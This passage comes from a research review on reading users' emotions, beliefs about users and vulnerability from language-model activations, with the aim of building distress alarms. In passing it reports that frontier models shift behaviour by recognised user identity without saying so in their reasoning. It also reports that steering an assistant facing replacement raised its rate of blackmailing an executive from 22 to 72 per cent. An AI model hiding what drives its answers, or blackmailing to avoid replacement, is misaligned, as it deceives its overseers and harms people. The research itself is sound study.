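| The model's beliefs in the natural collection | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The near-perfect scores are probably inflated. Each value had only four phrasings, and the test set contained new tasks but no new phrasings, so a probe could score well by recognising a handful of sentences. The drop is also hard to interpret because the labels changed meaning along with the text. The labels for the stated cues were what the user had said, while those for the natural collection were the model's answers in the multiple-choice test. The two kinds of label can disagree even if the probe works perfectly, because a model may discount a user's statement or weigh it against other signs. Using the model's answers as labels in both settings would remove that problem.

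Even so, a score barely above chance is good reason to doubt probes trained on convenient examples. A distress probe trained on sentences like "I'm devastated" could fail in the same way on the eviction message.

### An emotionally neutral default

The six values of perceived emotional state are neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited, which leaves out fear and hopelessness. Vulnerability is not one of the 13 attributes, although low income is one source of it.

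Emotional state is one of the eight interaction attributes, which were on average easier to steer than the social traits. Steering flipped 83 per cent of answers about interaction attributes in Llama, 68 per cent in Qwen and 67 per cent in OLMo, compared with 79, 59 and 50 per cent for social traits. Averaged over all 13 attributes, 72 to 78 per cent of the versions of a question produced the same top answer as the majority. At that rate, one or two of the six versions of the emotion question would typically produce a different answer.

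OLMo's most probable answer about the user's emotion was "neutral" for 82 per cent of the texts. A probe that always predicted "neutral" would be 82 per cent accurate but miss every distressed user. Its macro-F1 over the six values would be only 0.15, because its F1 would be about 0.90 on "neutral" and zero on the other five. An emotion probe's accuracy therefore means little without knowing how often the model answers "neutral".

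The neutral answer also appears in what the researchers call the default user. The 128-number vectors for different texts all resemble their average, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so only about a fifth of each vector's squared length (1 − 0.9² = 0.19) is specific to one user. When the researchers applied the probes to the average, they predicted much the same user for all three models, a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, neutral emotions and good intentions. The probes' confidence was high only for the good intentions, at 0.98.

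A neutral default is probably right for most requests, since someone who wants help with a spreadsheet usually shows no emotion. But "neutral" can mean either that the user seems calm or that the model has detected no sign of emotion, and the questions don't separate these meanings. The neutral option in the sample questions reads "unemotional tone", which correctly describes the eviction message even if its writer is terrified. An alarm built on this readout might therefore miss people who describe a disaster in flat language. Asking separately about the tone of the message and the state of the person, with a "cannot tell" option for each, would show whether the model distinguishes them.

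The similarity between models goes beyond the default. On texts where two models held different beliefs, the researchers rotated the first model's vector to fit the second model's space, then applied the second model's probe. The probe's output matched the first model's belief in 53 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent after a random rotation. The models may have learned similar impressions of people from similar text, but the researchers also trained all three sets of vectors to answer the same questions, which would make the vectors more alike.

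### Do the questions create the beliefs?

A model's answers to multiple-choice questions about its user may not show that it had a view of the user before it was asked. The model has to pick from a list, and the researchers rescale the probabilities of the listed letters to add up to 1, so even a model with no opinion produces a "belief".

The form of the question can greatly affect which gender Llama-3.1 assigns to a user. When Choi and colleagues asked it to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. In the multiple-choice test, the default user of Llama-3.1-8B is male. The conversations came from different collections, but the form of the question probably accounts for much of the reversal. Choi and colleagues found only two requests that revealed gender in the 8B model without a heavy bias, and none for other attributes or for the 70B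 model.

In Belief Self-Distillation, matrix A reads the activations from the conversation alone, so the question can't have put the information there. But those activations contain whatever the text implies, and the question may still prompt the model to draw the inference, as the appended words did for TalkTuner's reading probes.

Evidence from individual neurons is also mixed. In the infobox task of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, one neuron linked to gender identity accounted for 10 per cent of the model's output score for non-binary users and less than 2 per cent for others. But the task forced the model to name a gender, and the researchers found that its inferences did not sit at a fixed token position. This would be consistent with the model inferring the user's gender from cues across the message when an answer requires it, without storing an estimate at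 the last token. If the model infers emotion the same way, a probe at the last token could miss some of that information.

Choi and colleagues provide some evidence that decoders detect the information that drives a model's answer. Using a prompt that again called for a country, they found 14 neurons that influenced whether Llama named France as the user's country. Increasing these neurons' activity made Llama more likely to write "France" in the infobox and also raised the decoder's reading for France, even though the decoder had never been trained on such interventions.

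The objection is therefore much stronger against any single reading, such as "this user is neutral", than against the general claim that models form impressions of their users, because models also adapt to users without being asked about them.

### Acting on what the user never stated

Researchers call this adaptation implicit personalisation. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested it with film recommendations in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 50 matched pairs of conversations for each of nine groups defined by race, gender or age. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue to the group, such as a food, hobby or cultural reference, but never named it. The other had neutral filler instead. Both ended with the same request for five films.

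The cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups, depending on the model. All five models responded to cues for Black users and for children. None responded to cues for White users, possibly because the models' ordinary recommendations already suit them.

The researchers then compared the activations at the end of the request and computed

size of the internal shift = ‖activations with cues − activations without‖ / ‖activations for the request alone‖

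where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They used the layers that activation patching had shown to carry the effect. In the best case, Asian cues in Llama-3-8B, the size of the internal shift correlated at 0.87 with the change in the films' plot summaries. For Black cues, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across models. For White cues, which changed nothing, it never exceeded 0.34.

A correlation of this kind could arise because stronger cues change both the activations and the recommendations. Yan and colleagues got better evidence by removing the direction associated with a cue while the model wrote its answer. This often reduced the cue's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But they could remove one cue's influence without changing another's only in some models and for some attributes.

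These experiments avoid leading questions but, as with TalkTuner's steering tests, the effect may not depend on an inference about the *user*. Any mention of Kwanzaa, even of a friend's party, might prompt a model to recommend films with Black leads.

Two cues together changed the recommendations by 28 to 38 per cent less than the sum of their separate effects. If signs of distress combined in the same way, several mild ones in a conversation would change the reply by less than their individual effects added together.

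*Reading Between the Prompts* also found that models infer demographic traits from stereotyped cues, both in their activations and in their answers to targeted questions. Yan and colleagues took their cue categories from that paper, so the two studies are not fully independent. The concern in both is that people get worse or narrower answers because of a group the model has placed them in. Estimates of emotion could cause the same harm if they depend on the user's apparent gender, and the reassurance in the turbulence example may have depended on it.

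Most of this evidence comes from small models. In one set of experiments, steering three of them towards a user of higher socioeconomic status raised the salaries they recommended by 141 per cent. Tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in 2026 still found fairly strong stereotypes about gender, race and class. Whether those stereotypes changed how a model treated a particular user depended heavily on the prompt.

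### Adapting without saying so

A second Transluce study, from 2026, suggests that the reasoning many current models write out before they answer often doesn't show how they view the user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 different user identities and compared the answers. They did not look at activations, so the evidence is behavioural. They also supplied each identity as a name, an e-mail address and a short professional background, so the model only had to recognise it.

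The identities included well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities and ordinary members of the public. The tasks, such as grading another model's answer, had nothing to do with who was asking. In one task, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to follow through. Its estimate was 1.4 percentage points lower on average when the user was a well-known AI figure than when the user was an ordinary person. It was 5.0 points lower when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic.

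A judge model found signs in Claude's reasoning that it had recognised the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84 per cent). The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could see only summaries of the Sonnet models' reasoning. The drop in confidence for Askell was about the same when they switched reasoning off, so the effect does not depend on written reasoning.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and significantly so in the statistical sense in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so 64 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 30 per cent of the time. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3 per cent of the time, though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63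 per cent.

Traits stated in the context appeared more readily in Claude's visible reasoning than traits Claude recognised for itself, so the two differ there as well as in activations. When the context said that an unknown user's job was to test Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's reasoning discussed the user's identity in up to a quarter of responses.

Recognising a famous name is much easier than inferring fear from a request for a budget, and the shifts in this study were mostly small. But a model that softened its tone for a tenant it thought was frightened might show no more sign of this in its reasoning than the models in this study did. To detect it, a developer would have to compare how the model replies to matched messages or read its activations.

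## Emotion in activations, and whose emotion it is

Probes can easily find emotion in a model's activations, but it is much harder to tell whose emotion they have found. The user, the people the user mentions and the assistant's own reply can all activate emotion concepts within a few tokens of each other. Most studies of open models deal only with the emotion in a piece of text. The most detailed evidence about whose emotion it is comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published by Anthropic in April 2026.

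### Emotion in a piece of text

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on about 400,000 short Reddit-style texts labeled as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. More than half of the texts were real comments. The open model Qwen3-32B wrote or rewrote the rest and also supplied the labels. The researchers probed the last token of each text at five depths in two smaller models.

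| Depth in the network | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Last layer | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The input score of 0.14 is the same as guessing, but it doesn't measure how well wording alone predicts emotion, because the probe uses only the last token at that point. A classifier that counted all the words would probably score far above 0.14. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One text labeled "sadness" in the paper reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

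Probing was much more accurate than asking the model, but only when the model was small. In the smallest version of Qwen3, the probe identified the emotion correctly in about 72 per cent of the texts, and the model's own answers were correct for about 51 per cent. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 81 and 79 per cent. A developer who only wants to know what emotion a text expresses could therefore ask a larger model and lose little accuracy.

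In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) studied how models arrange emotions in activation space. They took neutral sentences and versions rewritten to express an emotion, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first direction ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Another seemed to concern how much control a person has, and a third how urgent the situation is. Fifty such directions were enough to place the emotions, although the model's activation space has 4,096 dimensions.

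The researchers then tested this space on eight collections of human writing in English and five other languages, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays. In versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, each emotion's average position in human writing lay in much the same direction as in the rewritten sentences, with average cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.93. The distances between emotions matched less well. In the chat-tuned version of OLMo 2, Reichman and colleagues found the spaces from different collections "essentially mutually unintelligible". Probes that used only the 50 directions had average accuracies of 0.34 to 0.39, above chance but far too low for an alarm.

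They also found that 75 per cent of the neurons in an average layer of Llama could separate a basic emotion from the others with an AUROC above 0.9, rising to 98 per cent for sadness. They concluded that emotion is spread throughout the network. But something as simple as text length could also produce such a widespread signal, because the researchers scored each neuron by its highest activation anywhere in the text, and a longer text offers more chances for a high one.

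If models have a general representation of sadness, a sadness vector made from one kind of text should work on another. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tested this in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, using tweets, people's descriptions of events, everyday dialogues and scenarios written by a language model. They used each vector to score pairs of texts, only one of which expressed the target emotion, and counted how often that text scored higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, a sadness vector made from the event descriptions ranked 96.5 per cent of the event-description pairs correctly, and one made from the machine-written scenarios ranked 93.5 per cent of them correctly. On tweets, the scenario vector did slightly better than one made from tweets, at 79 against 74.5 per cent. Guessing would be right half the time, and the scores are somewhat inflated because they come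 from whichever layer did best.

When the prompt told the same model to identify the emotion in a tweet, the best probe had an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.57 without that instruction. On the machine-written scenarios, accuracy was 0.97 either way, probably because their emotions are so obvious. A distress alarm would have to work without the instruction, since users who ask for a budget don't also ask the model to identify their feelings.

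Being able to decode an emotion from a model's activations also doesn't guarantee that the model can reason about emotions. Maheswaran and Desarkar tested models on harder scenarios involving several people and mixed feelings, with six emotions to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 27 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 43 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Gemma-2-9B scored 44 and 46 per cent. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

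The labels in these studies describe the emotion in a text, not the emotional state of a user. A probe can predict them without information about who wrote the text or whether the writer feels that emotion.

### How Anthropic built 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, which came to about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey the feeling indirectly, for example by describing a man who checks his bank balance every hour after his rent cheque bounces.

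The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then computed

emotion vector = average for that emotion's stories − average across all the emotions

This is the mean-difference method, with the other emotions as the comparison group. To remove differences unrelated to emotion, the researchers also recorded activations on neutral dialogues. They found the directions that accounted for half the variation in those activations and subtracted them from every emotion vector. Most of their tests used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

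The vectors passed several basic checks. Across large collections of documents, each vector was most active on passages that conveyed its emotion. The "desperate" vector made the model more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The main direction of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The researchers were not surprised by this correlation, since a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

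They next wrote 12 user messages that each implied an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog had died that morning. In another, the user had been out of work for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. The messages strongly activated the vectors for the emotions they implied, such as "desperate" for the eviction notice. That message resembles the eviction example, but its user also wrote "I don't know what to do anymore", which reveals more than the example's plain request for a budget with $640 until payday.

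In a further test, the researchers used templates such as a user's report of taking Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams. The emotion readings changed with the dose. This is the study's strongest evidence for the first premise, that activations carry more information than the wording reveals. A classifier that had learned from the stories which words go with fear would have no basis for treating 8,000 differently from 1,000. The vectors came from the same stories, so the knowledge that the larger dose is dangerous must have come from the model. Sofroniew and colleagues did not run such a classifier, but it is hard to see how one could match this result.

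### The user's message and the tone of the reply

The researchers took the readings for these messages at the colon after the word "Assistant", which is the last token before the reply. A high "sad" reading there could reflect the user's grief or the sympathetic tone of the coming reply. These two possibilities would be hard to distinguish for most of the 12 messages, because a suitable reply has much the same emotional content as the message.

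The researchers therefore wrote eight messages for which a suitable reply would have a different emotional tone from the user's. One user had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a colleague's recommendation. Another had had sharp chest pains for weeks and was sure they were harmless. The researchers measured the strength of each emotion vector twice, at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon before the reply. The two measurements had a correlation of only 0.11, so an emotion's strength in the user's message barely predicted its strength just before the reply. The "loving" vector was substantially stronger at the colon for all eight messages, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

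The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and measured the vectors there too. The reply readings had a correlation of 0.87 with those at the colon and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. Squaring these correlations shows that the colon readings account for about 76 per cent of the variation in the reply readings, and those at the end of the user's message for about 35 per cent.

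A probe meant for the user's emotion should read the user's own tokens. Researchers often choose the token just before the reply, but an emotion probe there would mostly measure the tone of the model's upcoming reply, and could register warmth and calm when the user is in despair. The correlations come from only eight messages, though, so they show that the two readings can differ but not how often they do in real conversations.

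### Negation, context and other people

A model combines an emotion word with its context gradually across its layers. In early layers, the word "sad" activates the sadness vector about equally in "I'm feeling sad" and "I'm not feeling sad". By the late layers, the activation is near zero for the negated sentence but still high for the other. A probe in an early layer could therefore flag users for emotions they have just said they don't have.

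Late layers also carry context forward into neutral text. In one pair of messages, a user said things had been either "really hard" or "really good" in their marriage, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" vector stayed somewhat more active in the good version throughout the identical sentences. The difference was much larger at the colon just before the model's reply, which would either congratulate the couple or be more cautious.

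The model's activations also link each emotion to the person who feels it. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people felt different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. When the word "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" has no emotional content, so the model must have retrieved the friend's emotion from earlier in the text.

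This partly answers the worry that a probe might confuse an evicted user with a user whose sister was evicted, because the model can keep track of who feels what. But the same "sad" vector activates no matter who is sad. To tell that the sister is the sad one, a monitor would also have to work out whom the text was about at the token where the vector activated.

### Present speaker and other speaker

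Conversation gives the model another way to distinguish between people. The researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and randomly assigned each speaker an emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then computed four sets of vectors, representing each speaker's emotion during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns.

The four sets formed two groups. The vectors for the human's emotion during the human's turns closely resembled those for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns. Both represent the emotion of whoever is speaking, so the researchers call them "present speaker" vectors. The other two sets, which represent the emotion of whoever is not speaking, also resembled each other.

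| Text being processed | "Present speaker" vectors | "Other speaker" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | The user's emotion | The assistant's emotion |
| The assistant's reply | The assistant's emotion | The user's emotion |

The two groups are nearly orthogonal (at right angles in activation space), so moving the activations along "the present speaker is afraid" leaves the reading for "the other speaker is afraid" almost unchanged. In a two-dimensional toy model, the first direction might be (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). Activations of (0.1, 0.8) during the assistant's reply would then mean a calm assistant talking to a frightened user. A probe that used only the first direction would read 0.1 and miss the user's fear.

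The vectors made from stories mostly resemble the present-speaker group, so they are suited to measuring the user's emotion during the user's message. Once the reply began, a monitor would have to switch to the other-speaker vectors to keep measuring the user's emotion. A probe that applied one direction throughout would mix the user's emotion with the assistant's. This could be one reason the mood probe on Llama-3.2-3B only partly separated the user's emotion from the tone of the conversation.

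Neither group is specific to the user or the assistant. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with the names of two generic characters, they got very similar vectors. They found no direction that specifically represented the user's emotion, such as "the *user* is afraid", although they could not rule one out. This makes little difference in an ordinary chat, because the other speaker during the reply is always the user. It matters more when a user pastes in an argument with a landlord or asks for a scene from a play, because the speaker at a given token may then be the landlord or a fictional character.

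Steering shows that the other-speaker vectors can affect how the model treats someone. The researchers gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and added one vector at a time while it replied. The present-speaker vector for "afraid" produced a frightened plea for help. The other-speaker vector for "afraid" produced reassurance that the user was safe, and the one for "angry" produced an apology. These last two replies are close to what a representation of the user's emotion should produce. However, the other-speaker vector for "loving" produced a lament for a lost woman, and the researchers saw clear effects on behaviour for only about half of the emotions they tried.

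The other-speaker vectors also partly reflect the present speaker's reaction. The present-speaker emotions closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. For a nervous other speaker, the closest were "impatient" and "grumpy". An other-speaker reading during a reply therefore combines an estimate of the user's emotion with preparation for answering it. Some of the overlap may come from the dialogues, since Claude wrote them and may have written natural pairings of emotions more convincingly than random ones.

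These results offer conditional support for the second premise, that the signal concerns the user. A monitor can attribute an emotion to the user if it also has information about whose turn it is and whether the user is speaking for themselves. Activations along a single emotion vector don't provide that information.

### The Tylenol message

The Tylenol message shows how an emotion reading can differ from the user's emotion even when the monitor reads the right tokens. The user says they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol and are no longer in pain, and asks for help getting more. The researchers compared a safe dose of 1,000 mg with a life-threatening one of 8,000 mg. In the early layers, the dose had no clear effect on the activation of the "terrified" vector. In the late layers, the activation was higher for the larger dose while the model was still processing the user's cheerful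 message. The difference was largest at the colon before the reply.

The reading may reflect the upcoming reply, since a sensible answer to an overdose will sound alarmed. This probably explains much of the rise at the colon, but it explains the rise during the user's own message less well, unless the model starts preparing its reply that early. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret that earlier rise as the model's assessment of the situation.

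The way they built the vectors makes this interpretation plausible. A story about a terrified character usually includes something terrifying, so the average over 1,200 such stories will contain both the fear and the danger. The "terrified" vector may therefore respond to danger even when nobody is afraid. It might also represent the fear the user *would* feel if they understood the dose, which is a judgement about the user but not about their present state.

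Researchers could separate these explanations by varying fear and danger independently. One user could be calm about a dangerous dose, and another could panic after a harmless one. The user could also describe a flatmate in each situation. If the vector tracked danger in every case, it would be a poor measure of distress but might still be useful for safety. An alarm based on it should go off at the Tylenol message, because the user urgently needs help and doesn't know it. The alarm would have correctly detected a vulnerable user, but a developer would be wrong to report that the user was "terrified".

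Other transcripts show the same ambiguity. When a hypothetical user said that they would kill themselves that night, the "desperate" vector was extremely active on the message. It was active again when the model urged the user to call a crisis line, most strongly on the direct appeals. The "loving" vector was stronger on the warmer phrases. During the reply, the "desperate" vector's activity seems to track the urgency of getting help more than anyone's feelings.

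The "desperate" vector can also be active when the user shows no distress. In one coding session, its activation rose when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to finish. The vector also influences the assistant's own behaviour. In a test where an assistant learned that a new system would replace it, steering towards "desperate" raised the assistant's rate of blackmailing an executive from 22 to 72 per cent. A monitor that checked the vector on every token could therefore flag a difficult programming task as a user in crisis.

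### When someone hides an emotion

People in distress often say that they are fine. Negation lowers activation along the ordinary emotion vectors, so a user's denial could hide their distress from a monitor that relies on those vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation of the emotion a speaker hides. They generated 100 dialogues for each of 210 pairs of a real and a displayed emotion. In one, an employee who has missed a third promotion and has medical bills to pay is privately desperate but tells a colleague that the person who got the job will do well. An introduction to each dialogue stated the real emotion, but the speaker's words gave no hint of it.

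The researchers computed a vector for each hidden emotion and examined the natural text that activated it most. The hidden-anger vector activated when people said that they weren't angry, or that something was okay, in situations where anger would be expected. The hidden-desperation vector activated when a character brushed off a question by saying it was just family stuff. These vectors pointed in quite different directions from the ordinary vectors for the same emotions.

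Steering showed that the hidden-emotion vectors represent the denial of an emotion more than the emotion itself. In one test scenario, David was grieving for his grandmother and a friend offered to help. With no steering, David said he felt lost without her. When the researchers added the hidden-sadness vector, he said he was fine and needed to be alone. When they subtracted the ordinary "sad" vector instead, he became cheerful. The researchers named the new vectors "emotion deflection" vectors.

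A deflection vector could be useful for detecting distress, because "it's okay" means something different from a person whose life is going badly. A monitor might treat high sadness deflection during the user's message as a reason to pay closer attention. But the natural examples contain a denial or an evasion, while the user in the eviction message only asks for a budget. The vectors also responded to some strongly positive messages, such as praise for the AI, and the researchers could not explain why. A monitor using them might therefore mistake grateful users for people hiding their anger.

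### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the current phrase and for predicting the next few tokens, whereas a person who receives terrible news usually stays upset while talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to train a probe that would detect a character's emotion at every token of the character's speech, even when the emotion was unrelated to the topic.

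They generated five kinds of scenario, each with an introduction describing how a character felt. They combined all five to train a logistic regression probe to choose between 15 emotions, and tested it on the 10 per cent of the data they held out. Guessing would score 0.07.

| What the character does after the introduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 0.71 |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 0.76 |
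| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 0.76 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.83 |

The probe did worse when the character expressed the emotion than when they hid it. This is odd for a probe of emotional state, and it weakens the apparent evidence that the model keeps track of what the character feels whatever they talk about. The way the researchers made the data may explain the difference. In four of the five kinds of scenario, a language model was given the character's real emotion before it wrote their words. It may have left traces of that emotion in the wording despite the instruction to hide it, much as the role-players in TalkTuner's conversations left traces of the user's gender.

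Only with the neutral topics could the character's words not reveal the emotion, because the researchers took existing, unemotional dialogues and generated only an introduction to go before them. The accuracy of 0.39 on these topics is therefore the most informative figure in the table. It is nearly six times chance, which suggests that some information from the introduction reaches the character's later words. But it is about half the accuracy in most of the other conditions, and this condition most resembles an upset person asking for help with a spreadsheet.

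The probe did not generalize to natural documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the activations were very weak overall. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of their generated data. They suggest that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model may represent it nonlinearly, so that a linear probe would miss it, or may recall it when needed instead of keeping it active.

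Attention makes this recall possible. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. At later tokens, the layer compares new queries with the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match. If a user mentions an eviction early on, the relevant keys and values remain available for as long as the message stays within the text the model can process, so the model doesn't need to copy a representation of the user's despair into every later token.

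Zhang and Zhong report a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They had two models reply to the Reddit-style texts and trained a probe to identify the emotion of the original text from a single token of the reply. The probe still worked hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded sooner. The models rarely expressed anger, so the probe was not just detecting an angry reply. But a long, calming answer differs from a cheerful one in almost every sentence, so a probe could identify the original emotion from the style of the reply. Each conversation also had only one message and one reply, with no later turn in which the user changed the subject.

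### Reading a user's mood over a long conversation

These findings make it risky to judge a user's mood from the latest token. Suppose the evicted tenant writes five messages, the first about the eviction and the rest about spreadsheet formulas. The "desperate" readings are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum (0.9) would raise an alarm, but the latest reading (0.1) and the average (0.28) would not. The low readings don't show that the tenant has calmed down, since they would be the same if the tenant were still desperate but concentrating on the formulas.

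A monitor could store the readings from every user message and combine them, perhaps giving less weight to older ones. The developer's formula, rather than any state inside the model, would then determine how long the monitor treats a person as desperate. If the formula took the highest reading, the monitor would keep flagging someone who had found a new flat by the third message, while an average would give little weight to one desperate message in a long conversation about other things.

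Alternatively, a developer could copy the conversation, add a question at the end about how the user feels, and read either the answer or the activations, without showing the copy to the user. Attention could then retrieve the eviction from the first message and the new flat from the third. The multiple-choice method for extracting a model's beliefs about its user works this way and includes perceived emotional state as an attribute. The same doubt applies, since the question may create the belief. Adding a question would also take extra computation each time, which removes some of the appeal of reading a signal that the model has already produced.

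To choose between these methods, researchers would need conversations in which users report how they feel at several points, including when they are talking about something else. The generated dialogues can't replace these reports, because the dialogues' labels describe what a fictional character feels throughout.

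## Distress, risk and vulnerability as things a probe could detect

A signal about the user can still measure the wrong thing for an alarm. An alarm should find people who need help, whereas researchers built the emotion vectors to find emotions. The third premise, that the signal tracks distress, therefore depends on what "distress" means and who decided which examples were real cases.

### Emotion, distress, risk and vulnerability

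An emotion is a feeling about something, such as fear of an eviction. Distress is broader and covers any suffering or strain. Risk of self-harm is the chance that a person will injure or kill themselves within some period, such as the next week. Vulnerability is susceptibility to harm of any kind, and a person can be vulnerable for years without coming to harm.

The four often occur together, but they can come apart, as in these invented cases.

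| User | Distress | Risk of self-harm | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widow in deep grief, with family around her and no wish to die | High | Low | Somewhat raised |
| A man who was in despair for months and is calm now that he has decided to die | Low | Very high | High |
| A cheerful user in a manic episode who is about to spend all their savings | None felt | Unclear | High |
| A contented child asking about dinosaurs | None | Low | High, because of age |
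| A lonely person who talks happily to a chatbot every night and has stopped seeing friends | Low while the chatbot is available | Low | High and probably rising |

A perfect distress probe would flag only the widow, who may need an alarm least.

A developer could train separate probes for distress, risk and vulnerability, but each would need labels from a different source. Distress labels could come from users themselves, since people are usually the best judges of their own distress. Nobody can observe risk directly, so researchers would have to check forecasts against what later happened to many people. Someone in a manic episode may be a poor judge of their own vulnerability, and a clinician or relative would have to supply the label.

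### Three sources of vulnerability

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, argued that vulnerability seems central to bioethics but that bioethicists have done too little to work out what it is. Some writers use the word for a condition all humans share, since anyone can fall ill or lose the people they depend on. Others use it only for particular people who are susceptible to particular harms.

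The same three philosophers later edited a book of essays that keeps both uses and sorts vulnerability by its source. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vulnerability* describes the scheme. *Inherent* vulnerability is part of being human, though children and sick people have more of it than most adults. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as having $640 and nowhere to sleep. *Pathogenic* vulnerability is situational vulnerability caused by serious injustice or by an attempt to help that makes matters worse.

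Pathogenic vulnerability is the closest of the three kinds to vulnerability that a relationship creates. If the lonely user gets comfort from a chatbot and then stops answering friends' calls, the chatbot's help has made them easier to harm. They could be badly hurt if the chatbot's personality changes or if they lose access because they can no longer afford the subscription.

The three sources of vulnerability would leave different traces in a conversation. Age is a lasting trait and one source of inherent vulnerability, and the age probes described earlier already detect it, at least when a child's writing reflects their age. A user may mention an eviction only once. Dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks, and a single message might contain no sign of it.

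Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, objects that this scheme still doesn't explain how one concept can refer both to a necessary fact about all humans and to a circumstance that only some are in. The first meaning doesn't help an alarm, because a probe that labeled every user "vulnerable" would always be right. The alarm needs a comparison, such as "more likely than most users to lose money to a scam".

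Armstrong's title points to a further difficulty. A disposition is extrinsic if it depends partly on a thing's surroundings, as a key's power to open a door depends on the lock. Two users with the same temperament and debts may differ in vulnerability because only one has a sister who would offer a place to stay. Unless that user mentions the sister, the model's activations can't contain that difference.

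### Probes for self-harm

Researchers have come closest to an alarm with probes for self-harm. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, tested four small chat models on two collections of social media posts. From the first, X-Sensitive, they took 200 posts that annotators had labelled as self-harm and 200 that had none of the collection's six kinds of sensitive content. From the second, SH-Detection, they took 600 posts, half of them about self-harm. They trained a probe on the last token of each post at every layer. These are the AUROCs at the best layer:

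| Model | X-Sensitive | SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Results varied more between collections than between models. The researchers suggest that X-Sensitive contains more figurative language and that SH-Detection has cleaner labels. A detector tested only on SH-Detection would have seemed much better than one tested only on X-Sensitive. Neither collection contains conversations with a chatbot.

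The study does not compare its result with a baseline that uses only wording, such as a classifier that counts words. Such a classifier would easily separate the study's example of an ordinary X-Sensitive post, which praises a team's performance in a game, from its self-harm example, which uses the word "suicidal". It might do worse on the figurative posts, but without the comparison it is unclear how much of the 0.97 comes from anything beyond vocabulary.

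The errors on X-Sensitive suggest that the probes partly detected a topic. Most of the posts they missed used metaphor, referred to pop culture, or discussed self-harm in a legal or news context. Most of their false alarms were posts by mental health campaigners, posts that opened with a content warning, or descriptions of someone else's crisis. A probe that responds to crisis vocabulary would make both kinds of error.

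Some of these errors come from the labels, though. If a post about a court case is labeled "self-harm", a probe that ignores it is marked wrong, even though an alarm should ignore it because the writer may be in no danger. SH-Detection has the reverse problem. It counts a post that reads "done with the stress" as ordinary because its label covers self-harm and not distress, although the post expresses strain and might deserve a kind reply.

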